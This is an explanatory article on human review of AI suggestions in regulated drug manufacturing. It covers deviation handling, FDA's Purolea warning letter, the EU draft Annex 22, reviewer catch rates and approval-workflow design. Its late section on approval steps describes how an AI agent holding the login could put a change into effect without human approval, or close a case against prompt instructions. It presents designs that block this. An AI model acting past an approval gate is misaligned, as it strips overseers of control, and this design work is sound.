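# Human approval of AI-suggested actions in regulated workflows

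## AI suggestions and human approval in drug quality work

Human approval of AI-suggested actions, usually called "human-in-the-loop", means that an AI tool proposes a step in regulated, documented work and a named person must respond before the step takes effect. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally backed rules for making medicines consistently and documenting the work, has required people to sign many decisions since long before drug manufacturers used AI. AI tools now write some of what those people sign, and it is hard to tell from a signature whether the person checked the content first.

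### One deviation from report to closure

Much of the interest in AI centres on deviations, which are recorded departures from an approved procedure, specification or expected result. GMP-Verlag notes in *What is a deviation?* that there is no universal definition, so each company has to set its own. Richard Jaenisch of Open Biopharma, speaking in PharmTech's *Manufacturing Intelligence Episode 1* (2026), called deviation management the most significant use of generative AI in the industry.

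In an invented example, a plant fills vials with an injectable medicine and has to keep its cold room between 2 and 8 °C. One night the room warms to 11 °C and stays above the limit for 90 minutes with a tank of drug solution inside. A technician starting a shift at six finds the alarm.

The technician opens a record in the electronic quality management system (eQMS), the software in which the company manages its deviations, changes and approvals. A good record is specific. *Deviation management in NHS aseptic units*, NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service guidance for hospital units that prepare sterile medicines, lists among other things a factual description, the time and place, the name of whoever found the problem, a first assessment of impact and a risk rating. An AI tool can already write much of this text. Arora's *How Generative AI is Transforming Deviation Management* describes a set-up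 in which the investigator answers a fixed series of questions and Microsoft's Copilot assistant turns the answers into a formatted report, which qualified staff must review and approve before it becomes a GMP record.

Next someone assigns a severity class, commonly minor, major or critical. GMP-Verlag, in *Criticality classifications of deviations*, suggests using the scheme that PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, wrote for its inspectors. Under that scheme a deviation is critical if the resulting product endangers patients or puts them at significant risk. The class can determine how much work follows. In Outsourced Pharma's *How Amgen Uses AI Tools To Improve Manufacturing Deviation Investigations* (2019), a speaker explained that staff at the drug maker Amgen ranked deviations by risk and did not necessarily investigate the low-risk ones, though they tracked them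 for recurrence. At a company that works this way, nobody may look for the cause of a deviation classed one step too low. An AI tool can make a suggestion at this step too, by reading the description, the written procedure and earlier cases and proposing a class.

Containment means limiting the damage. The technician moves the tank to a working cold room and quarantines it. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) lists this step after classification, but in practice a sensible technician does it before using the computer.

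An investigator then looks for the root cause, often with a method such as the "5 Whys", asking why each problem occurred until they reach an underlying cause. Suppose the door did not seal because its gasket had worn out, and the gasket had worn out because nobody had put it on the maintenance schedule. At this stage, an AI tool can search old investigations for similar events and propose causes for the investigator to test.

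The fixes go into a corrective and preventive action (CAPA) plan, which sets out measures to fix a deviation's cause and stop it recurring. *Enhancing Pharmaceutical Product Quality With a Comprehensive Corrective and Preventive Actions (CAPA)* distinguishes these measures from the immediate remedy, which deals with the problem but not its cause. Deciding what to do with the warm tank is a remedy. Replacing the gasket and adding a line to the maintenance schedule are corrective actions, and inspecting the plant's other cold rooms is a preventive one. A language model can also draft the CAPA plan.

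The quality unit must then approve the plan. Rombach and colleagues stress that the person who investigated the deviation cannot also approve the CAPA. The quality unit is the part of a drug company, independent of production, that must approve or reject procedures, records and batches. In the United States this duty comes from the "current" GMP (CGMP) regulations. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) covers a manufacturer that the Food and Drug Administration cited for relying improperly on AI to meet those regulations. Some months after approval, somebody checks that the cold room has stayed in range (the effectiveness check), and the quality unit closes the case.

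An unresolved deviation can hold up the release of the vials, because the quality unit reviews the batch record, the complete record of how the plant made and tested the batch, before releasing it. Nearly everyone involved would therefore like the case to close quickly, which puts pressure on the person reviewing an AI suggestion. Mayer-Negm (2025), in *It's not the AI,… it's the way you use it*, interviewed six senior quality professionals at five drug companies, who described investigations rushed to meet deadlines and root-cause analyses that stopped at "human error".

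### A well-formed answer can still be wrong

Before language models, a form or a fixed script did the mechanical part of this work. For example, a script might mark any temperature excursion above 8 °C lasting more than an hour as major. Such a rule can be bad, but it gives the same result every time, and anyone can read it to find out why. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text, may give different answers to the same input, and no one can look up the rule it followed.

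Rombach and colleagues use severity classification to show how this changes the workflow software. When a case reaches that step, their proposed system gives the LLM a description of the deviation, excerpts from the company's procedures, and figures on how staff classified past cases. The system accepts only "minor", "major" or "critical" as an answer, and checks that "critical" also triggers the mandatory notice to regulators. If an answer fails either check, the system prompts the LLM again and specifies the fault.

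These checks are sensible because they stop a model from inventing a fourth class or skipping a step. But in the cold-room case, both "minor" and "major" pass all of them. The software can confirm that the step took place and that the field holds a permitted value, but not that the value is correct for the tank. Rombach and colleagues similarly say that formal methods alone cannot establish whether a CAPA plan addresses the root cause, which is the most important thing to know about it.

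*Can Foundational Large Language Models Assist with Conducting Pharmaceuticals Manufacturing Investigations?* (Salami, Smith-Goettler and Yadav, 2024) describes an early experiment at the drug maker Merck & Co. that found an example of this kind of error. The researchers gave three LLMs the full text of 20 real investigation reports and asked for five facts from each, including the date, the manufacturing site and the root cause. All three models got every date right. One report did not mention the site, but it named the company that owned the product and an outside contractor in a certain state. Claude-2 answered with the company's own plant in that state, and when asked for its reasoning, it gave a chain of inference from the company to the state to the plant. In several other reports, GPT-4 and Claude-2 gave a major contributing factor as the main root cause. The researchers scored those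 answers as acceptable because they judged that better prompts could mostly fix them, a standard that is reasonable for an experiment but rather lenient for a CAPA plan.

Those models are long obsolete, so their error rates are a poor guide to current tools. The kinds of error last longer, partly because some of them start outside the model. Kayla Britt of Britt Biocomputing gives an example in Med Device Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Classify* (September 2026). A tool drafts a deviation summary and cites an out-of-date version of a procedure. The quality team calls it a hallucination, meaning that the model made it up. After several days, the team and its data scientists find that the search component fetched the old document because nobody had removed it from the index. The model had accurately summarised what it received. A hallucination and a retrieval fault look identical in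 the draft, and a team that guesses wrong will write a CAPA for the wrong part of the system.

Britt's second scenario in *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026) is more awkward for anyone who relies on a person at the end of the process. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out several steps and uses tools, reads batch records and passes only the exceptions to quality staff. It checks one result against a limit in a current, approved document for a different strength of the product. The result falls within that limit, so the agent flags nothing, and the quality staff approve the record without having been shown an exception to judge.

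### What companies use now

FUJIFILM Biotechnologies, which makes medicines under contract for other drug companies, uses generative AI in deviation investigations much as the cold-room case suggests. Its chief digital and information officer, Mike Tomasco, described the system at a conference in Las Vegas, and Health Data Management reported the talk in November in *Fujifilm uses AI to help investigate manufacturing deviations* (2026). The software helps staff write up events in consistent language, which is useful because different shifts and sites may use different words for the same fault, and a later search can then miss the match. It also searches roughly twenty years of records and suggests root causes and a line of investigation.

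People still do most of the hypothetical investigator's work. They check whether the earlier cases match the conditions of the current batch, work out what the event means for that batch, choose the corrective action and close the case. Tomasco gave no figures for time saved or for the suggestions' error rate. Health Data Management notes that such a tool could rank an event that looks similar above one with a more relevant cause. An investigator who started at the top of the list would then begin with the less relevant event, perhaps with some confidence.

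Eli Lilly has used AI to look for trends across many deviations. *Applying AI/ML to Deviation Trend Analysis*, a set of slides by Lilly quality adviser Coyne (2026), describes software that groups records by the meaning of their free text. An LLM names each group, and a dashboard shows the results. A subject expert then opens the underlying records and decides whether a group is a real trend that needs action. Coyne sees a benefit in showing every reviewer the same groups, since reviewers working by hand tend to find different trends in the same data. That is probably right, but it also means that if the software splits one problem across two groups, every reviewer starts from the same split.

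Merck & Co. (known as MSD outside North America) has moved from its 2024 experiment to a system that retrieves past deviations and suggests next steps. In *MSD explores applying generative AI to improve the deviation management process*, Salami and Vyas name over-reliance on the suggestions as a risk and mostly confine AI-written content to low-risk areas.

It is unclear how common these practices are. *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation* (Anderson, August 2026) reports a poll of a trade webcast audience in which 16% of respondents said their organisation used AI or automation in GMP documentation with formal governance and human review. Another 28% were running limited pilots, and 28% were exploring uses. This audience is not a representative sample of the industry, and better numbers are scarce. *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, a 2026 review, found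 that the evidence on LLMs in pharmaceutical quality work comes mainly from industry reports, with few peer-reviewed studies.

Practitioners largely agree on the division of labour. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk* (August 2026), Arif Azad, a director of engineering validation at Pfizer, described the standard position, in which the system may draft, summarise, flag or prioritise, and a qualified person reviews the output and makes the final decision. Mayer-Negm's interviewees likewise did not think LLMs were fit to determine root causes or CAPAs on their own. This agreement about who decides leaves open what that person does just before deciding.

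### Two reviewers, one suggestion

Any output that an AI tool proposes for a workflow, whether a class, a text or an action, is a suggestion. The approval step is the point where the workflow stops until an authorised person responds to it. That person has three options:

- Accept: use the suggestion as it stands.
- Modify: use it after changing it, for instance by correcting the class and keeping the rest of the draft.
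- Reject: refuse it and follow another path, such as asking a senior colleague to classify the case from scratch.

Suppose the tool proposes "minor" for the cold-room deviation and gives a plausible rationale: the same room had three earlier excursions of similar length, staff classed all three as minor, and no product was harmed. These facts are accurate, but the earlier excursions involved a different medicine, which the company had shown to be stable for a day at room temperature. Nobody has data above 8 °C for the solution now in the tank, so the correct class under the plant's procedure is "major".

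One reviewer reads the rationale, finds it reasonable and accepts the suggestion within a minute. A second reviewer opens one of the three earlier records, notices the product name and looks for stability data on the current product. She finds none, so she changes the class to "major" and adds a sentence explaining why.

The first review was nominal because it produced a signature but would not have stopped a wrong suggestion. The second was meaningful, which requires a reviewer who has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and who does change it when the suggestion is wrong. Even a diligent reviewer may give only nominal approval if he can't see the stability data, has forty more cases in the queue, or must justify every disagreement with the tool to his manager. Such reviewers are not unusual, if research on automated advice in medicine is a guide. PharmTech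 (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians performed worse when the advice was wrong or incomplete.

If the tank had held the older medicine, "minor" would have been correct, and both reviewers would have accepted it and left the same entry in the eQMS. Most suggestions from a decent tool are correct, and the approval of a correct suggestion is therefore very little evidence of how it was reviewed.

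### An illustrative site

In an example with invented figures, a site records 2,000 deviations a year, and an AI tool proposes a severity class for each. The proposed class is wrong for 4% of them, or 80 deviations a year.

The site handles eight deviations a day over 250 working days, and the AI suggests the wrong class about once every three days, or for one deviation in 25. A reviewer who accepted every suggestion unread would still sign all 2,000 records in the year and classify 1,920 of them (96%) correctly.

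This reviewer differs from a careful one in catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that a reviewer corrects or rejects. At a catch rate of zero, all 80 wrong classifications enter the record. At 50%, 40 do, and at 90%, 8 do. The harm also depends on whether the tool overstates or understates a deviation's severity. Calling a minor deviation major leads to an unnecessary investigation, but if the tool calls a major deviation minor, the site may never investigate it.

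## What manufacturing rules require of the person who approves

Neither American nor European manufacturing rules set a minimum share of errors that people approving AI suggestions must catch. The American regulations specify who must approve and give those people the power to refuse. A July 2025 draft from European regulators goes further. It would require some companies to monitor how consistently their reviewers perform, and all companies to keep LLMs out of the decisions that matter most to patients.

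### The quality unit's power to reject

The main American rule is 21 CFR 211.22, a 1978 federal regulation found in eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*. Paragraph (a) gives the quality unit "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs, including drugs that another company makes under contract. It also gives the unit authority to review production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that staff fully investigated any that did. Paragraph (c) makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure or specification that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The other two paragraphs cover laboratory facilities and the unit's own written procedures. A companion rule, in eCFR's *Production record review*, requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records.

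In the cold-room case, the quality unit can therefore refuse to release the vials, whatever the production schedule, and it must confirm that someone fully investigated the warm night. The rule does not depend on who or what wrote the document under review, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could apply it to AI without rewording it.

Meaningful review requires information, competence, time and authority, and the regulations cover these unevenly. 21 CFR 211.22 makes authority explicit, and the duty to review records implies access to much of the information. On competence, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) cites 21 CFR 211.25, which requires education, training and experience suited to a person's function. Time is covered least, since the regulations require an adequate number of qualified people but don't limit how many records one person may approve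 in a day.

### The Purolea warning letter

*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the warning letter that DLA Piper's lawyers wrote about, was FDA's first prominent case involving AI in drug manufacturing. FDA issued it on 2 April 2026. A warning letter is a formal notice that the agency considers a company to be breaking the law and may seize its products or go to court if it does not fix the violations. Purolea, of Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic products, including "Dermveda Extra Strength Shingles Relief".

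Purolea's use of AI was only one of its problems, and probably not the worst. Investigators who visited in October 2025 found insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. Purolea had released products without testing them for microbes and had accepted its suppliers' test certificates without verifying them. Its quality unit had not made sure anyone reviewed batch records before release.

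Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A master production record is the template that staff follow for every batch of a product, so a mistake in one can recur in every batch until somebody notices. FDA wrote that a company using AI to write these documents must review them "to ensure they were accurate and actually compliant with CGMP", and that Purolea's failure to do so violated 211.22(c).

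FDA also took one exchange with the company as evidence of over-reliance. Its investigators found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without first doing process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. When they pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known of the requirement because, as FDA wrote in the letter, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

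Purolea has stopped making drugs. FDA wrote that if the company starts again and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised human representative of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent.

FDA's complaint was that nobody at Purolea had reviewed the documents, not that a reviewer had missed something. Drapeau writes that the documents went into use without "adequate" review, which blurs this distinction. The distinction matters for companies with a working quality unit because they already have people who sign. The letter is good evidence that FDA will treat a missing review as a violation, but it does not show how FDA would treat the reviewer who accepted "minor" for the cold room within a minute. The agency's wording about accuracy suggests that a signature on an unread document would not be enough.

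The exchange about process validation is more useful for designing a review, because it shows that a reviewer who checks only the text on the screen can catch wrong statements but is unlikely to catch omissions. A conscientious person at Purolea could have read every document the agents wrote and corrected every error, yet still have missed the absence of process validation, because no sentence mentioned it. Only somebody who already knew the requirement would have noticed.

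Taken literally, FDA's demand about future use is very broad. If the tool produces four outputs for each of the 2,000 deviations a year at the illustrative site (a summary, a severity class, a likely cause and a CAPA draft), the quality unit would have to clear 8,000 outputs a year, or 32 every working day, on top of its other work. A load like that encourages nominal review. But FDA made the demand in a warning letter to one company with serious failings, and a warning letter does not create a general rule. According to Potter's summary in *Innovating Regulation* of a panel later that month, FDA's Adam Fisher described the letter's main message as the need for human intervention, overview and ultimate responsibility. That description is compatible with a lighter check on low-risk outputs, but it doesn't establish that FDA would accept one.

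### The Qualified Person and the European draft

In the European Union, every licensed manufacturer must have a Qualified Person, a named individual who gives the final approval for each batch. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person certifies that the company made and tested it in line with GMP and the product's marketing authorisation. The Qualified Person can rely on colleagues' work and usually has to, since nobody can repeat every check on a batch. If the quality staff wrongly accept a "minor" rating for the cold-room deviation, the Qualified Person may see only a closed case with a colleague's signature on it.

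Annex 11 of the EU's GMP guidelines, on computerised systems, already applies to the software in which approvals take place, including its electronic signatures. Annex 22 would add rules for AI. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it in cooperation with PIC/S. Two FDA staff also serve on the drafting group, according to Potter's summary of a panel at which Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' group, spoke. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from the international association of research-based drug companies, notes that EU annexes are regulation and not only guidance, and that countries outside the EU may adopt this one through PIC/S.

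The draft itself, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, is six pages long. It covers AI models in critical applications, which the drafters define as those with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Within that area it admits only models with three properties:

- The model learned its function from data, and nobody programmed it explicitly.
- It is static, so it does not go on learning during use.
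- It is deterministic, so identical inputs give identical outputs.

A model that inspects photographs of filled vials for cracks can have all three properties. Under the draft annex, generative AI and LLMs count as lacking the third, and "such models should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use them in non-critical work if qualified and trained people, called a human-in-the-loop, are always responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit the intended use. For such work, companies "may" consider the rest of the annex where it applies.

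Whether an LLM may propose a severity class for the cold-room deviation therefore depends on whether that task is critical, and the draft doesn't list critical tasks. A company could argue that the impact is not direct because a person decides. But the draft covers only critical applications, and two of its sections deal with models that inform a human decision, so an application can evidently be critical even when a person makes the decision. The company would have a better argument for a task that has little effect on the product whatever the result, such as correcting a report's grammar. That argument is harder to make for proposing a class that may determine whether anyone investigates a warm tank of medicine.

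Agents are similarly hard to classify. As Drapeau observes, the word "agent" does not appear in the draft. The exclusion applies to an agent built on an LLM because it is generative, but a company has to work out whether it applies to each part of the system.

### Less testing of the model, more monitoring of the reviewer

Section 3.3 bears most directly on the person who approves. It applies where a model gives input to a human decision and "where the effort to test such model has been diminished". The company should then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process".

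In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance adviser Sachin Bhandari calls this a trade in which a company can test the model less if the person becomes a documented and monitored part of the process. Bhandari finds documenting and monitoring the person harder than testing the model, since most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. Drapeau also concludes that a company should qualify a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task, and must reassess that qualification if the supplier updates the model.

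Some arithmetic shows what the trade involves. If a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers have a catch rate *c*, the share of wrong suggestions that enters the record is

*e* × (1 − *c*).

At the illustrative site, a catch rate of 50% lets through 40 wrong classes a year, not counting correct suggestions that a reviewer changes for the worse. If the site tested less thoroughly, it might install a tool that is wrong 8% of the time, twice as often as the present one. It would then get 160 wrong suggestions a year, and its reviewers would have to catch 75% of them to keep the final number at 40. They might manage it, since people may stay more alert when they find errors often. But the site cannot know without measuring the catch rate, and the draft does not set one for it to meet.

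Under Section 10.5, a company that has tested the model less and relies on an operator should keep records of the process. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model, this may mean "a consistent review and/or test of every output from the model", following a written procedure. Because the wording is "may", a company with a thoroughly tested model could presumably justify checking a sample, whereas FDA's demand of Purolea made no exceptions.

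The draft also makes a process expert, someone who knows the manufacturing step well, responsible for describing the model's intended use and setting the results it must achieve in testing before it goes into use. Under Section 4.3, headed "No decrease", those results should be at least as good as the performance of the process the model replaces. The draft adds that a company should therefore know how well the existing process performs.

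Drapeau believes that most companies have never measured the error rate of the human processes they want to automate. To measure it for severity classification, a site could have two experienced people independently reclassify 300 closed deviations without seeing the original classifications, and have a third person settle any disagreements. If they concluded that staff had misclassified 18, the baseline error rate would be 6%, and a tool with an error rate of 4% would pass because its rate is lower.

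The tool would at least pass on average accuracy. If the staff's 18 errors mostly overstated severity and the tool's errors mostly understate it, the tool could be more accurate than the staff but also more dangerous. The draft partly addresses this by letting a company set different criteria for different subgroups of cases, such as subgroups divided by the severity of defects. A site could require that the tool miss no more truly major deviations than its staff do. Section 4.3 is also awkward for a tool that assists a person rather than replacing one, because it compares the model with the old process. The comparison that matters to a patient is between the old process and the model together with its reviewer.

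### When the reviewer has only the model's reasons or confidence to go on

Section 8.2 requires someone to review why a model reached its answers as well as whether they were right. During testing, the system should record which features of the data contributed to each decision. This might be a heat map of the areas that most affected the result for an image, or a score for each input for tabular data or text. Reviewing these features should be part of approving the test results. If a vial-inspection model rejects cracked vials because of a reflection that happens to appear in all the photographs of cracked ones, it may score well in testing and fail when the lighting changes. Reviewing the features gives a person a chance to notice that the model is relying on the reflection.

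Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool read descriptions of deviations, asked a few questions, and proposed a risk class along with material for the CAPA. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. In a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared the results by site and saw that one site's deviations were always classed as medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a description lacked familiar terms such as "sterile", the tool scored the deviation low or medium, including some that should have been high risk.

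A person who looked at the features on data from the first plant might well have approved of "sterile", since it is a sensible word to pay attention to in a sterile plant. Only test data from the packaging site would have revealed the fault. The draft would call for that data, because test data should include all the subgroups and a geographical site can be one of them. Section 10.5 would have helped less, because the most it contemplates is people reviewing every output. People did that in this case and still missed the error, which was visible only across many records. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before it uses the tool at a site the tool has not been trained on.

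Under Section 9.2, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction, where applicable, and the company should set a threshold for that score. If the score is very low, the company should consider having the model mark the case "undecided". The draft does not specify what happens next, but in most workflows an undecided case would go to a person without a suggested answer. This would help the reviewer by removing the option of simply agreeing with a suggestion.

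This works only if the model is wrong more often when its confidence is low. A company can check this for a conventional classifier by testing whether about nine in ten of the cases scored at 90% are correct. Drapeau argues that the method suits LLMs badly, because the probability a model assigns to its next word is not an estimate of whether the statement is true. An LLM can assign high probability to every word of a fluent but entirely wrong sentence. Drapeau makes a related objection to using section 8 on LLMs, which is that a model that has to explain its answer produces more text, and this text may be plausible without describing the computation that led to the answer.

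### The dispute over generative AI in critical applications

Ib Alstrup, an inspector at the Danish Medicines Agency who leads the drafting of Annex 22, explained the case for excluding LLMs from critical applications at an industry conference in December 2025. McGhee (2026) summarises the talk in *Innovation and Regulation*, but the agency has not vetted the summary. Alstrup argued that LLMs hallucinate and that their training pushes them to answer when they should admit they do not know. The drafters were debating whether to keep the ban, allow LLMs in critical applications with human oversight, or allow them with technical guardrails, which are software controls on a model's inputs and outputs.

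Alstrup doubted the second option because people become less vigilant when they review AI outputs over a long period, particularly if the outputs are usually right. According to McGhee, the drafters accept that the same weakness affects non-critical work, where their text relies on a human-in-the-loop. Their position is consistent if errors in non-critical work do little harm, but it means they have limited faith in their own human-in-the-loop clause.

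Drapeau adds problems that would remain even with an attentive reviewer. The draft requires a company to keep its test data separate from the data used to train the model. A company that buys access to a commercial LLM cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot prove the separation. The draft also requires control over changes to the model, but the supplier may change a hosted model on its own schedule. Conventional validation relies on past tests to predict future performance, and Drapeau thinks these gaps make that prediction less reliable.

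Industry bodies object mainly to where the draft sets its limits. IFPMA calls the draft "very prescriptively and restrictively" worded and would rather have regulators start from existing rules and add requirements only for hazards that those rules miss. In its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) argues more specifically that the draft may not be truly risk-based in the sense of ICH Q9, the international guideline on quality risk management, because it appears to sort AI applications into two classes. Before the draft appeared, the European industry federation EFPIA had proposed an alternative in *Application of AI in a GMP manufacturing environment* (2024), which was to weigh the context in which a company uses AI, how much the AI controls, and how much humans are involved in the decision.

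FDA has taken an approach closer to this. Its draft guidance of January 2025, as Drapeau describes it, has companies assess in seven steps whether a model is credible enough for a defined use. IFPMA explains that regulators working in this way combine the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision into "model risk". Influence is how far the decision rests on the model's output compared with other evidence. An LLM that suggests a severity class would have less influence if a reviewer also examined the stability data.

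The critics are right that determinism is a poor measure of safety. A fixed script that marked every temperature excursion as minor would be deterministic. The packaging-site tool could have been repeatable and still have underrated the same deviations every day. Drapeau also points out that GMP has always depended on people, who are not deterministic, and controls them through procedures, training, monitoring and named responsibility.

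Repeatability still has some value. It lets a company rerun a failed case to find out what went wrong, and it makes a finite test more informative about later use. A risk-based rule would also need another safeguard in place of the ban, and in practice that safeguard is often the reviewer. If a company counts human review as reducing the model's influence, its risk assessment is only as good as the review. In the cold-room case, the reviewer accepted "minor" within a minute, so the model's influence stayed close to 100%, regardless of what the paperwork stated. IFPMA names the erosion of human oversight as a hazard that may be more common with the human-like output of LLMs. It recommends training and qualifying reviewers and making their responsibility clear. These steps seem necessary, but IFPMA offers no evidence that they are sufficient.

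### The June 2026 workshop and the state of the draft

The consultation ran from July to October 2025. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 public comments in its notes of a February meeting with industry associations. McGhee's account of Alstrup's talk gives 5,600, perhaps because the two counted differently. At the February meeting, the associations asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they had no current position on the points raised.

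By May the drafting group was considering whether the text could focus less on whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic, and more on its impact on product quality and patient safety and how to reduce the risk, Cuddy told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*. Alstrup had already mentioned replacing the word "critical", which some readers had misunderstood, with language about high impact and low detectability.

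An error has low detectability when later checks are unlikely to reveal it. Sterility testing, for example, destroys the vials, so a laboratory can test only a few. If one vial in a hundred is contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, so even a perfect test would usually pass the batch. If a reviewer wrongly accepts an AI suggestion that a breach of sterile conditions was harmless, the final test will probably not reveal the mistake. An error in a document that three other people must use the next day is more likely to be found.

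EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June, and the drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session the next day. EMA published its questions to the experts on the event page, *Good manufacturing practice*. It asked how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, and what evidence would show that they work. It asked what human oversight a company still needs once it has guardrails, and whether that oversight is enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient", and whether an LLM might sometimes take so much effort to control that a company should not use one.

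These last questions matter because a purely risk-based rule tends to rest on the assumption that enough controls can make any risk acceptable. If that isn't true of some decisions, the annex will need a list of specific exclusions even after the drafters abandon the blanket exclusion. The obvious candidates are decisions where errors would cause severe harm and be hard to detect, because a reviewer's mistake there is least likely to be corrected later.

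EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a presenter for each of the six topics, all from industry federations or professional societies. The session on human oversight had 35 minutes for the presentation and 20 for questions. The choice of presenters is understandable, since industry has most of the practical experience and EMA had also invited academics and regulators. But an industry presenter has little reason to volunteer what share of errors a company's own reviewers catch. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, which it had apparently not published by early December 2026.

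Annex 22 is still a consultation draft. In February, EMA expected to publish the final version by the end of 2026. The inspectors' work plan set the same date for giving the Commission a final text, according to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*. By June, the expected publication date had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a data steering group. The exclusion of LLMs from critical applications is therefore the regulators' latest published proposal, and inspectors cannot yet cite it as a rule. A European site that uses an LLM to classify deviations today works under the general GMP guidelines and Annex 11, and the reviewer who accepts a suggestion is as responsible for it as if a colleague had written it.

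## How an approval step works: accept, modify, reject

In an eQMS, approving an AI suggestion may take only a click and a signature. The software has to hold the case during review, record exactly what the reviewer saw, and prevent anything the reviewer didn't approve from taking effect. Otherwise, even a careful reviewer may approve one version of a document while the system files another. Most detailed designs for this kind of software come from research on software agents, not from drug companies, so their test results are only indirect evidence of how they would perform in a drug plant.

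### The states of a suggestion

Designers usually describe an approval step as a set of states with permitted moves between them. The names vary by system, but a step for approving deviation work needs roughly seven states.

| State | What the software must do | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Save the suggestion with its evidence and check its format | Review, or another attempt by the tool if a check fails |
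| Under review | Save the state of the case and hold every later step | Any of the five states below |
| Accepted | Record who approved which version, recheck the facts, then act once | The next step in the process |
| Modified | Save the original, the change and the result, then repeat all the checks | Acceptance, or review by a second person |
| Rejected | Record the reason and block the suggestion | A person does the step without the tool |
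| Escalated | Send the case to someone with more authority and keep holding | That person's decision |
| Expired | Take no action and alert somebody | A new request or escalation |

*XFlow* (2026) describes a system for programming the joint work of several agents. It has a similar sequence, in which a value is proposed, validated and then committed. "Validated" means only that the value passed structural checks. A valid value that is waiting for a person has the state "pending human", and a value that failed a check or that a person refused has the state "invalid". Separate states help people see why work has stopped. If the vials from the cold-room case are stuck and the production manager sees "pending human", she knows to find the reviewer.

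A GMP system should probably have separate "invalid" statuses for LLM answers that fail a format check and answers that a person has refused. Automatic retries make sense after a failed format check, but after a refusal they are likely to wear the person down.

### Why the process model should choose the next step

In many agent frameworks, developers describe the workflow in the LLM's prompt, and the LLM decides what to do next. The prompt might include an instruction to get the quality unit's approval before closing a case. The LLM may follow this instruction nearly every time, but it could also mistake "fine by me" in an email thread for an approval, or miss the instruction among a hundred pages of records. Rombach and colleagues consider prompt instructions insufficient for regulated work. They also point out that catching a violation afterwards is a poor remedy, since the violation can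 be a regulatory finding even if the company detected it.

The proposed alternative is "compliance-by-construction". A process model, a formal map of the steps and their permitted order, determines which steps are open at any moment, and the LLM only does the work inside an open step. Drug companies already have such maps for deviations. In the severity example, the process model opens the classification step and the LLM only supplies the class. If the map has an arrow from classification to human approval and none from classification to closure, the LLM cannot close the case, however it interprets its instructions.

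An approval step works only if the agent has no other way to act. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how agents weaken an old safeguard in software development, where the person who approved a change to a program typically also held the login that put it into effect. Now the agent may hold the login while the person reviews the change somewhere else, so the change can go through without approval. The paper proposes giving the login to a separate component that acts only when it finds a valid approval record. At a drug plant, this would mean that the agent's account has no permission to close deviations or change the status of a batch.

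Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the part of their design that checks whether every route to an action passes through the right approval. They ran it on 999 artificial workflow plans, some sound and some with an approval that was missing, of the wrong type, or present on only some branches. It sorted all of them correctly, but the researchers had planted the faults themselves, and they did not try the design in a working approval system. Rombach and colleagues likewise write that the feasibility of compliance-by-construction "remains to be demonstrated". Workflow software has enforced the order of steps for human staff for decades, which makes the idea less speculative. The new and untested part is mostly making an AI agent follow that order.

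The guarantee is also limited to missing approvals, skipped steps and steps in the wrong order. Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover wrong judgements, so the reviewer who accepted "minor" for the cold room within a minute would pass every structural check. They add that the extra complexity may not be worth it for low-risk processes.

A process model can also enforce separation of duties, which bars the person who investigated a deviation from approving the resulting CAPA. The rule is meant to make investigators persuade someone who did not take part in the investigation. The software can record everyone who worked on the investigation and block their accounts from the approval step.

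AI drafting opens a loophole in rules that require one person to write a document and another to review it. An investigator who has an LLM write the CAPA plan could argue that the tool is the author and he is only the reviewer. If the eQMS records it that way, he can satisfy the rule alone. The person who ran the tool and supplied its inputs should therefore count as an author.

### Waiting, escalation and expiry

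A review may take ten minutes, or a week if the approver is on leave. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes one way to handle the wait. The software saves a snapshot of the agent's work, sends the request to the approver and suspends that chain of steps while the agent works on other tasks. After approval, the software restores the snapshot and resumes from the point where the work stopped, so the details of the action cannot change during the wait.

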